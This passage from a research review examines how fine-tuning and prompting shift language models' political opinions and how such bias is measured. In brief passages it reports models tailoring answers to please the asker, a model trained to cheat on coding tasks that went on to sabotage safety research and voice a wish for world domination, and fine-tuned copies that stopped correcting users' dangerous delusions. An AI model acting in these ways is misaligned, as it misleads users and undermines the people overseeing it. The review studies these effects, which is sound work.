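where θ is the model's tendency to decline, β is the value of θ at which a model declines that item half the time, and α is how sharply the item separates models. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow probabilities above one.) Take two models whose θ is one unit above and one unit below β. If α is 2, they decline 88% and 12% of the time, so the item distinguishes them well. If α is 0.5, they decline 62% and 38% of the time, and the item says much less about which model is which.

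The second stage estimates how far left or right each model is, using only the replies that take a stance. It allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to differ in meaning from one statement to another. The most informative statements at this stage were that everyone should have access to state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

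The unmodified models scored between their liberal and conservative copies, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chatbots are less biased than earlier studies claimed. The high rate of declining supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3.5 seldom takes sides on such statements unless a test forces it to. But a score between two deliberately partisan copies needn't be near the centre of public opinion. Since GPT-3.5 took a stance in only about 820 of its 11,025 replies, its position on the scale also reflects a small and probably unusual part of its output.

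The comparison also has a serious confound, because the models were tested under different instructions. The liberal copies were told to reflect progressive values and the conservative copies to reflect conservative values, while the originals were only described as conversational assistants. An instruction alone might have made GPT-3.5 take sides, so the table can't show how much of the drop in declined questions came from fine-tuning. Testing the originals with the political instructions, and the copies without them, would separate the two effects.

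### Models that adjust to the person asking

A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models on the 500 most partisan of their Pew questions, the Compass and a Pew typology quiz, each under six conditions. One condition had no introduction, as in most audits. In two others, the asker claimed a party: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. The remaining three introduced the asker as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation, a researcher from the progressive Center for American Progress, or a university researcher auditing AI. The prompts were otherwise identical.

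For the Pew questions, the Wasserstein distance measured how far a model's answers were from those of each party's supporters. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of answers match, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the ordered options, as a share of the maximum. If a model always picks the first of four options and Republicans split evenly between the first and second, half the probability has to move one step out of a possible three, so the distance is about 0.17.

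Accommodation is how much closer a model's answers are to the asker's party than with no introduction. It ranged from 0.060 to 0.092 for the conservative asker and from 0.003 to 0.017 for the progressive one. On average, the models moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive. With no introduction, they were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of these questions. That share fell to 14–43% for the conservative and rose to 85–93% for the progressive. The models showed a smaller imbalance in the same direction with the think-tank researchers, and their answers changed very little for the university auditor.

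Across the six models, those that leaned furthest left moved most for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and least for the progressive (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel therefore reject the argument that the models have a fixed left-wing ideology and learned in training to resist conservative cues. If that were so, the models furthest to the left should have moved least for the conservative.

This is good evidence against resistance but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. A model that already answers like a Democrat has much more room to move right than left. If all six models give similar answers to a conservative, the ones that started furthest left must move furthest to reach those answers. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that such limits would produce both correlations.

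Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time and the one Republicans prefer 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. So the usual audit prompt may already suggest a left-leaning audience. But a left-leaning model might simply assume that the asker shares its view. Törnberg and Schimmel also caution that models' reports about themselves may not reflect how they produce answers.

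A smaller test suggests that the left lean doesn't come only from models adjusting their answers to suit academics. On the same 30 questions, the researchers introduced the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree or an ordinary American. The average distance from Democrats changed by −0.008, 0.032 and 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5's distance rose more than average for the ordinary American, from 0.17 to 0.32, but was still far from the 0.82 it reached for the conservative.

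Törnberg and Schimmel didn't fine-tune any models, but their result matters for the paired experiments because a right-trained copy may have learned to answer as if its audience were conservative, rather than to take conservative positions with everyone. Researchers could check by asking both copies the same questions while introducing themselves as progressive, as conservative, and not at all. If the gap between the copies stays about the same in all three cases, a change in the presumed audience can't explain it.

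### Counting the phrases of Congress

Rozado's comparison with speeches in Congress uses neither questionnaires nor judges. He collected remarks from 2010 to 2022 and ranked two-word phrases by a chi-square statistic, which is high when one party uses a phrase much more than the other. To remove congressional jargon, he kept only phrases that were also reasonably common in *New York Times* articles, then took the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party.

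He had each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures. He then compared how often the 2,000 phrases appeared in the model's text and in each party's speeches, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where P and Q are two sets of phrase frequencies, M is their average, and KL is the same measure of difference as in the penalty for leaving an earlier model. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. A model's slant is

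JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative number means that it sounds more like the Democrats. Rozado tried the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results had a correlation of 0.80 with the outlets' bias ratings from AllSides, a media-rating company.

LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT scored on opposite sides of zero. The prompts contained no statements to agree with or options to choose from, so neither model could have got its score just by changing how it responds to them. Among Rozado's measures, this is the best evidence that political fine-tuning changes more than how models answer test questions.

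RightwingGPT only slightly preferred Republican phrases, but fine-tuning shifted its language further than that preference suggests. Its starting model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sounded more like Democrats than Republicans, as did every other ordinary chatbot in the study, so fine-tuning had to move it past the midpoint.

Phrase counts have a weakness too, because they measure vocabulary rather than positions. A text that condemns the phrase "illegal immigrants" still contains it. Rozado's copies could also have learned each side's wording along with its arguments from the partisan magazines in their training sets.

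### The controls a paired study needs

A study that trains one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right needs at least five controls to show that the political content changed the model's views. Rozado, Chen and colleagues, and Agiza and colleagues each left out at least one of these controls.

1. A non-political fine-tune, with examples of the same number, length and format as the political ones. It estimates the general effect of training. Researchers have to choose the text carefully, because even an apparently harmless subject can shift political answers, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found with sports loyalties.

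2. A balanced fine-tune, on the same political questions but with answers that favour neither side. It shows what training on the subject does apart from the slant. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, copies of GPT-4.1 trained on balanced answers about economics landed to the right of the original. If left and right copies had moved equally far from such a balanced copy, the right one would still seem to have moved further from the original.

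3. Several phrasings of every question, including different introductions of the asker. The gap between the copies should keep its direction across all of them.

4. Free-text answers, with the share that declines reported separately from the balance among the rest. A follow-up question can also test whether an answer has anything behind it. The sports study asked for ratings from 0 to 9, then asked the models to explain some of the more radical ones and checked whether the explanation contradicted the number.

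5. A measure that needs no judge model, such as Rozado's phrase counts or the forced choices in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, which the researchers scored by matching letters. Forced choices can hide a wish to decline, and phrase counts can mistake vocabulary for opinion, so either one should accompany free-text answers rather than replace them.

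## How narrow datasets shift opinions on unrelated topics

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, the model also moved to the right on the economy, so it must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. What it means to say that a chatbot's tilt comes from its inputs depends on how much of such a shift comes from the small dataset and how much was already in the model.

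### Two hundred questions about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, by Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat, reports the most detailed experiment on this effect. The researchers used a language model to write three answers to each of 200 economics questions, one right-wing, one left-wing and one balanced. The answers are in dry academic prose, make defensible claims and pass content moderation. The researchers checked by keyword search and by hand that the answers stayed on economics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, with four passes through the data.

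One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue, and an economist could defend any of the three answers to it. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, so taxes on consumption are better. The left-leaning answer is that capital income and wealth belong mostly to people at the top, so taxing them is essential to a progressive system. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and ease of administration.

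The researchers measured political lean by having GPT-4.1 itself score each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift, Δ, is the change in the average score of five replies to each prompt, so a negative Δ is a move to the right.

They define breadth as the range of topics absent from the training data on which the average Δ differs significantly from zero. They tested ten such topics, including criminal justice, the environment, health and cultural taste, and both partisan copies shifted in the intended direction on all ten. The shifts extended to everyday matters such as holiday plans and food. Replies to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

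The judge was also the model under test and could have blind spots, so Graham and colleagues added two checks that don't need a judge. On 159 questions with a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the right-trained copy picked the left-leaning one 23% of the time and the left-trained copy 84%. On 1,506 Pew survey questions, they subtracted each model's closeness to Republicans from its closeness to Democrats, with closeness measured from 0 to 1. The original scored 0.047, the right-trained copy 0.008 and the left-trained copy 0.072. These shifts are small but in the expected directions. Training had not simply damaged the model, either. The original solved 94.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and all three academic copies stayed within half a point of that.

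### From a tax answer to a policing answer

Graham and colleagues think that the model infers an ideological identity from the economics answers and applies it to other topics. On the web, a writer who gives a right-leaning answer about taxes, such as that taxing capital drives away investment, probably also holds other views common on the right, perhaps including support for tougher policing. Learning such links in pretraining helps a language model predict what an author will write next. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a growing body of evidence that models do learn them, well enough that researchers can use a model to predict how people with a given social background vote.

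Suppose the original model answers policing questions as a mixture of two kinds of author. Market-friendly authors support hiring more police 70% of the time, and all others 30% of the time. If w is the weight the model gives to market-friendly authors, then

P(supports more police) = 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w)

With w at 0.25, the model supports more police 40% of the time. Training on the tax answers, none of which mention the police, makes market-friendly authors a better guess. Their weight, w, therefore rises, say to 0.9, and support for more police rises to 66%. The trained copy more often writes that extra officers deter crime by raising the expected penalty, where the original might have listed arguments on both sides.

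The weight on one kind of author can shift quickly because weak clues add up. If a market-friendly author is only 10% more likely than the others to write each training answer, 20 answers multiply the odds of such an author by almost 7, and 200 answers by about 190 million. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, and 200 answers written by one model aren't independent clues. Still, the calculation shows why a dataset doesn't have to be large or strongly partisan to shift a model's opinions.

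The 70% and the 30% come from earlier training. If only 20% of market-friendly authors in the pretraining text had supported more police officers, fine-tuning on the same tax answers would have reduced the model's support from about 28% to 21%.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a similar account of assistant training in general. During pretraining a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, and later training adjusts which character the assistant is. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, as if the training had shown that the assistant was a malicious character. When Anthropic explicitly asked for cheating in the training prompts, Claude did not express this desire. Anthropic is confident that this account describes an important part of how current assistants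 work, but less sure that it is complete.

### What five examples in a prompt can do

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can show what the model already contains. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 a prompt with five of the economics questions and answers, presented as its own earlier replies, and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples and averaged the results. They call the gap between the fine-tuned and the prompted model "amplification". The table shows the change in lean score for each model.

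| Topic | Trained on right-leaning answers | Prompted with five of them | Trained on left-leaning answers | Prompted with five of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

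The left-leaning columns are good evidence for the bundle explanation. Five answers about economics moved the model's replies on criminal justice almost as far as full training did. None of those answers concerned crime, so the link between left-wing economics and left-wing views on crime must already have been in GPT-4.1.

The right-leaning columns are harder to interpret. Prompting with five examples had most of the effect of full training on economics but little effect on other topics. The prompted model didn't move right on four of the ten topics, and on criminal justice it moved slightly left. The paper presents prompting as a low-compute preview of which way fine-tuning will push a model, but this holds much better for the left-leaning data than for the right-leaning data.

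One possible reason, roughly the one the researchers suggest, is that GPT-4.1's safety training restrains a prompted model more than a fine-tuned one. Another is that five examples may be too few to suggest a conservative author rather than a libertarian one, since many free-market economists also want shorter prison sentences.

The two methods also used very different amounts of text. The fine-tuned copy was trained on 200 answers, four times each, while the prompted model was given five answers once. All 200 would come to roughly 30,000 words, which fits in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. If the model's opinions on criminal justice still hardly shifted with all 200 in the prompt, that would be stronger evidence that fine-tuning itself contributes to the shift.

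### Country music, office policy and sports teams

If a dataset shifts a model's opinions by implying a kind of author, it doesn't have to be about politics. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, such as whether the assistant prefers country or hip-hop and what to play for children. The right-coded answers fit a working-class conservative who likes Johnny Cash, and the left-coded ones fit a progressive who likes hip-hop and indie pop. The copy trained on the right-coded answers moved by −0.30 on criminal justice and −0.31 on the environment, about as far as the copy trained on right-leaning economics. The copy trained on the left-coded answers moved by +0.20 and +0.13 on the same topics.

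Other datasets resemble what a company might use. One had fifty questions about workplace subjects such as hiring, performance reviews and pronouns, answered in the style of a human-resources consultant who looks for systemic causes behind individual complaints. Training on it moved the model left by an average of 0.15 across the ten topics, compared with 0.17 for the left-leaning economics set. Another sixty-two practical questions about business and finance were answered from each side. Training on the left-leaning answers moved the model left by 0.13, and training on the right-leaning answers moved it right by 0.14.

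Training also changed how often the model chose "right" as a direction, which suggests that it activates something like a political label. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the original model chose "right" 44.5% of the time, the copy trained on right-leaning economics 49%, and the left-trained copy 36%. Choices between east and west, which have no political meaning, didn't change.

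Fine-tuning on sports teams did not shift political opinions as expected. Owen Terry, a student at Columbia University, built two datasets for *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Every example is a question about the assistant's favourite team, with an answer. The 99 answers in one set are teams from the American South, and the 98 in the other are teams from coastal states. Terry fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each set and asked both copies to answer nine questions with a rating from 0 to 9, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

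Both copies changed a good deal, but in much the same way. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained copies spread theirs across more numbers. Both copies' answers became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The general effect of fine-tuning (G) was large, and the effect of political content (P) was close to zero.

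This is hard to reconcile with the bundle explanation, because at least one model does connect teams with politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that when a user claimed to support the Dallas Cowboys, whose fans are among the most conservative in American football, ChatGPT refused requests in the same pattern as for a declared conservative. Qwen may have learned this link less well. Terry's data also don't describe a realistic person, since no fan has 99 favourite teams, and states such as Florida are both Southern and coastal. A fairer test would use answers from one imaginary Cowboys fan about games, players and weekends.

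Such excuses are easy to find after the fact. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objects that persona explanations could have fitted most of the evidence equally well if it had shown the opposite. If training on insecure code hadn't made models malicious, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners. Another participant replies that for some results, such as a model answering as if it were the 19th century after training on old bird names, the opposite would be hard to explain. The commenter wants surprising predictions made in advance. Terry did make a prediction before seeing the result, but it turned out to be wrong.

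### Neurons that several topics share

If a model's opinions on different topics are linked, the model should use some of the same internal parts for those topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for shared neurons in four small Llama and Qwen models. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces a number, called its activation, for every token the model reads or writes.

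Using Chen and colleagues' dataset, they trained a left copy and a right copy of each model on each of the six topics. They ran both copies on the same text and scored every neuron by how much its activation differed between them:

score = √( average over tokens of (a_right − a_left)² )

For each of six topics, the researchers selected roughly the 5% of neurons that changed most. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons, and the other selected neurons topic-specific. The general ones made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so the neurons that changed most were largely the same across topics.

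To test whether these neurons affect a model's answers, Zhang and colleagues recorded their activations in a right-trained copy and inserted them into the original model as it generated text. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved the original model's answers right on all topics, while inserting those of neurons specific to one topic moved its answers mainly on that topic.

They then tried to stop the spread. They repeated the right-leaning fine-tuning on each topic but froze the general neurons, so that training couldn't change their output weights. To measure the spillover they took the shift on each of the five other topics, on a political scale from −1 to 1, and calculated

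R = √( average of (score after training − score before)² )

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average R fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing randomly chosen neurons instead gave an average of 0.69. The drop was largest after training on crime (0.85 to 0.43) and smallest after training on science (0.55 to 0.51). The model still moved right on the topic it was trained on, and the grammar and relevance of its answers hardly changed.

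The paper reports an average reduction of about 20%. For three of the four models, that figure matches the absolute fall in R, about 0.2 points on the scale. As a share of the original spillover, the reductions are between 33% and 40%. By either measure, most of the spillover remained, so the frozen neurons can't be the only way training on one topic affects another.

Another reason for caution is that the score doesn't allow for how much a neuron normally varies, so very active neurons could make the list for every topic without having anything to do with politics. Freezing equally active neurons would be a better control than freezing random ones. The researchers also tested freezing only on right-leaning data. Their test prompt asked the model to write from "a leaning perspective", which may bring out a political slant the model wouldn't otherwise show.

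*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support using a different method. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read political lean from the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the parts of the model that pass information between words. The best classifier was right 90% of the time. Adjusting the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, moved the model's answers on the Political Compass toward the chosen ideology. The model evidently represented left and right internally before anyone fine-tuned it on political text.

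### Opinions or tone?

The small dataset may only change how a model answers, making it blunter or more willing to go along with whatever a prompt suggests, without giving it any particular set of opinions. Terry offers this as one explanation of his result, since his data taught the model to state preferences it normally denies having. He also allows that the trained copies had become partly incoherent.

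Some of Graham and colleagues' findings point the same way. They rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style while keeping the content. In the run that compared the two styles, the right-trained copy's shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11. In another test, they rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, without changing the facts. The copy trained on them became far more credulous about alternative medicine and religion, and it corrected users' dangerous delusions less firmly. Since the facts were the same, this broad shift came from the tone or the sort of author it implies.

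The tests of extreme views give mixed evidence. The researchers wrote 85 prompts to probe for hard-right views and 85 to probe for hard-left views. Many of these prompts were leading. They had a judge score the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. They also asked eight open questions that only name a group or topic and ask what the model thinks, and collected 20 replies to each.

| Copy of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme replies to open questions |
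|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |

On the leading prompts, the right-trained copy scored almost as high for hard-left views as the left-trained copy, and the balanced copy matched the right-trained copy for hard-right views. A weaker tendency to resist the user explains both results, which a bundle of right-wing opinions can't do. On the open questions, which gave the models nothing to resist, the balanced copy gave no extreme replies, while the right-trained copy gave them in more than a quarter of cases. These were mostly claims about inherited or cultural differences between ethnic groups, in the same academic prose as the training data. The left-trained copy's worst replies, such as arguments that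 political change requires violence, were responses to leading prompts.

Tone is a weaker explanation for the direction of the shift. The left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers share the same dry style and respond to the same questions, yet they moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions on all ten topics. Neither bluntness nor incoherence explains this. The researchers also gave the model a written instruction to answer as a market-minded economist. This strongly changed its tone but shifted its views on other subjects less coherently than five sample answers did.

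The same question arises in research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrow harmful data to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that promotes such behaviour and responds most strongly to pretraining text quoting morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened single features in four well-behaved open models. In one of them, this produced harmful answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The model could therefore behave badly without fine-tuning on harmful examples, much as the bundle explanation would predict for political opinions.

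But Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the web pages that most activated these features didn't reliably make a model misbehave, even though many of the pages were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same pages did. The form or phrasing of the text mattered as well as its subject. Agiza and colleagues similarly found that partisan posts without instructions barely changed their models.

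Tone and opinion may not be separate causes, since style is one of the clues to who is writing. Either way, much of the effect of a few hundred examples depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Steering a model with so few examples is therefore evidence for the influence of all the inputs together, not of the small dataset alone.

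## Whether some political directions are harder to reach

Researchers have often found that a model moves further in one political direction than the other, but they don't agree on which direction is easier. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. Displacement is how far a model moved from its baseline. Proximity is how close it ended up to the position it was pushed toward. Researchers usually report proximity as the distance remaining, so a smaller number means the model came closer.

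### Equal pushes, unequal results

Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers 80% of the time and right-leaning answers the other 20%. The log-odds of a left-leaning answer are log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Training adds 2 to the log-odds in one copy and subtracts 2 in another:

pushed left: 1.386 + 2 = 3.386, or 97% left-leaning answers

pushed right: 1.386 − 2 = −0.614, or 65% right-leaning answers

The copy pushed right went from 20% right-leaning answers to 65%, a shift of 45 percentage points, while the copy pushed left went from 80% left-leaning answers to 97%, a shift of only 17. Measured by how far the answers moved, this model is much easier to push right. It is much easier to push left if the measure is how close each copy came to always answering from one side, since the copy pushed right ended 35 points short of that and the copy pushed left only 3.

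The whole difference comes from the model's starting point of 80%, not from resistance to either push. The difference still matters to anyone who wants two equally partisan copies. To bring the copy pushed right within 3 points of its target, training would have to lower the log-odds by about 4.8, more than twice the original push.

### Steering with prompts

In a recent study, Bućan and colleagues compared political directions by changing models' instructions rather than their weights. They replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with a description of a political character, 70 to 250 words long. The 12 characters covered four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), each in a moderate, a strong and an extreme version. The most extreme economic leftist, for example, regards all wealth as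 structural theft. Seven commercial models answered a 70-item political quiz ten times as each character and ten times without a character, which gave 63,700 answers.

The table shows the averages for the four extreme characters. The quiz scores each axis from 0 to 100. Displacement combines movement on the economic axis and on a social axis that runs from tradition to progress, while the remaining distance covers only the axis the prompt targeted.

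| Direction of the prompt | Displacement | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

On economics the two measures give opposite results, as in the worked example. The models moved further toward the right but ended closer to the left-hand end. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to the starting points, since six of the seven models began on the left economically. The figures fit that explanation well. Right-wing prompts put the models at about 11 on the economic axis, where 0 is the right-hand end, and left-wing prompts put them at about 92. A model that started at 52, almost at the centre, would have moved about equally far in either direction.

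Grok-4.3 was the only model to start right of centre on economics, at 45.8, though like the other six it started on the progressive side of the social axis. If starting points explain the imbalance, Grok should have moved slightly further left than right on economics. One model so close to the centre isn't enough to settle whether they do, but the researchers have released every raw answer, so anyone can check how far Grok moved in each direction.

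The models' starting points don't explain the social results. All seven began on the progressive side, so the libertarian prompts should have brought them closer to their target than the authoritarian prompts did, but the authoritarian prompts came closer. The choice of axis may be part of the reason, because a character who distrusts state power needn't reject tradition. The quiz's government axis, which runs from authority to liberty, suits these prompts better. On that axis the models started at about 56. The authoritarian prompts moved them 50 points to about 6, and the libertarian prompts moved them 29 points to about 85. If both sets of prompts had brought the models equally close to their targets, starting at 56 would have made the authoritarian shift 12 points larger. The actual difference was about 21 points, so the starting point can't explain all of it. The authoritarian characters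 may have been written more forcefully.

The most extreme left-wing prompt was also less effective than the strong one. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers when playing a revolutionary than when playing a strong leftist. They chose the neutral option only 1.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% without a character, so they weren't avoiding the questions. Safety training might have made their answers more moderate, but the quiz's scoring could also explain the result. A revolutionary might reject a proposal to regulate markets that a moderate leftist would accept, and the quiz would count that rejection as right-wing.

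Some combinations of views were harder to reach than either left or right. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked for positions on two axes at once. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the usual pairings (economic left with progress, economic right with tradition) than to the unusual ones. This would fit with models having learned political views in bundles, though the quiz itself may also link the two axes. Building an economically left-wing, socially traditional assistant may therefore be harder than only moving one to the right.

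Open models also tend to shift more in response to authoritarian prompts. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the 62 propositions of the Political Compass to seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered as 200,000 invented people, first from ordinary descriptions of jobs and interests, then with a political label added. The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction and usually had the larger effect. The left-libertarian label moved all the models with 70 billion or more parameters as intended, but it moved three of the four smallest to the right on economics.

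A left-leaning baseline can explain why a push to the left has little effect, but not why it shifts a model in the wrong direction. The label may have caused that shift, because in American usage a libertarian usually favours free markets, and a small model may respond to "libertarian" more than to "left". If so, these models had trouble understanding the instruction, and the result doesn't show that they resist left-wing economics.

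Prompting results like these, or the much larger adjustments that Törnberg and Schimmel's models made for conservative askers, don't show how far training will move a model in each direction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* compares the two methods directly. On 25 economics questions kept out of the training data, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). An instruction to answer as a market-minded economist moved it 0.35 to the right, while the left-wing counterpart moved it only 0.13 to the left. Fine-tuning the same model moved it by similar amounts in both directions, 0.23 to the right and 0.26 to the left.

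### A balanced start that still tipped left

Chen and colleagues reported a case in which a model that started near the centre moved further left than right, which suggests that starting points don't explain every imbalance. They trained Llama-2-7B on answers about gender and sexuality and tested it on immigration, where the original model scored −0.02 on their scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). One hundred left-leaning examples moved the score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning ones hardly changed it. With the full set of about 1,000 examples, the score was −0.82 after left-leaning training and 0.22 after right-leaning training.

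The same two copies showed the opposite pattern on the economy, where the original model scored −0.66. The left-trained copy moved 0.27 further left, and the right-trained copy moved 1.25 to the right. A researcher would have concluded that the model was several times easier to push right if they had tested only the economy, but easier to push left if they had tested only immigration.

The obvious explanation for the immigration result is that GPT-4's right-wing answers on gender were much milder than its left-wing ones. Milder training data should produce a smaller shift, and the shifts differ by about the same ratio as the data do.

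But Chen and colleagues also trained copies on topics with much better-matched answers. Their appendix gives the results for immigration. The table shows scores calculated from the published shares of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning replies. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored −0.29 on immigration.

| Training topic | Left and right answers themselves | Llama-2-7B after left training | Llama-2-7B after right training | GPT-3.5 after left training | GPT-3.5 after right training |
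|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | −0.98, 0.35 | −0.82 | 0.22 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Race | −0.99, 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.84 | 0.78 |
| Economy | −1.00, 0.88 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −0.84 | 0.78 |
| Guns and crime | −0.98, 0.86 | −0.76 | −0.02 | −0.95 | 0.71 |

Differences in how partisan the examples were can't be the main reason for Llama's imbalance. The left-leaning and right-leaning economic answers were almost equally partisan, yet the left-leaning ones moved Llama's views on immigration 0.78 to the left, while the right-leaning ones moved them only 0.22 to the right. The right-leaning answers about guns didn't move those views at all. GPT-3.5 was trained on the same answers and ended up almost as far right as left, even after training on the mild ones about gender.

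The cause must therefore lie in Llama or in how Chen and colleagues trained it, since the two models also differed in size and in the number of passes through the data. The original Llama scored near zero on immigration because its replies were split almost evenly, with 50% leaning left, 48% leaning right and 2% neutral. Training on right-leaning economic answers cut the left-leaning share to 30%, but nearly all of the difference went to neutral replies, and the right-leaning share rose by only about a point.

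Llama may have learned a stronger link between left-wing economics and support for immigration than between right-wing economics and opposition to it. Many free-market writers favour open immigration, so the pretraining text could easily contain such a difference. The difference would be specific to those two subjects, since Llama doesn't seem harder to move right in general. On guns, where it also started near the centre, the same two economic copies moved by similar amounts, 0.63 to the left and 0.54 to the right.

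### Changing the zero point

The shifts were more even in the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues. Across ten topics absent from the training data, GPT-4.1 moved by an average of −0.19 after right-leaning training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. But the copy trained on balanced answers also moved right, so how even the shifts look depends on whether they are measured from the original model or from the balanced copy.

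The table measures changes from both the original model and the balanced copy. The original model is the right baseline for seeing how a fine-tune will change an existing chatbot. The balanced copy is a better baseline for testing whether left-wing and right-wing content have equal effects, because it has also learned to write about economics in dry academic prose. The figures come from the researchers' appendix, and negative numbers mean a move to the right. The rows use the same three measures as before: the judge's scores, closeness to Democrats rather than Republicans on Pew questions, and the share of left-leaning picks in forced choices.

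| Model and measure | Right copy, from the original | Left copy, from the original | Right copy, from the balanced copy | Left copy, from the balanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, judge | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4.1, survey | −0.039 | +0.025 | −0.026 | +0.038 |
| GPT-4.1, forced choice | not published | not published | −0.37 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3, judge | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
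| Gemma-3, forced choice | −0.18 | +0.07 | −0.11 | +0.13 |

The first row differs slightly from the headline averages because it comes from a later round of scoring that included the balanced copy. The left and right shifts are nearly equal when measured from the original GPT-4.1, but the left shift is about two-thirds larger when measured from the balanced copy. On the survey questions, the right copy moved further than the left when measured from the original, but less far when measured from the balanced copy.

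The oddest result came from Gemma-3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. By the judge's scores, its right-trained copy ended slightly to the left of its balanced copy. On the forced choices, which need no judge, the right-trained copy moved two and a half times as far from the original as the left-trained copy did. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Gemma for half as long or with smaller adapters. The judge's scores suggest that Gemma is much harder to move right, while the forced choices suggest that it is easier, so these results are poor evidence that either side is harder to reach.

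The balanced copy is an imperfect zero point too. Graham and colleagues think that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1. The copy may also have moved right because it learned to be balanced, which shifts a left-leaning model to the right. On the unused economics questions, the original scored 0.54 and the balanced copy scored 0.50, exactly the middle of the scale. Writing style also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly tone, the copy trained on them moved only about 0.015 to the right on the ten topics, compared with 0.05 for the academic version.

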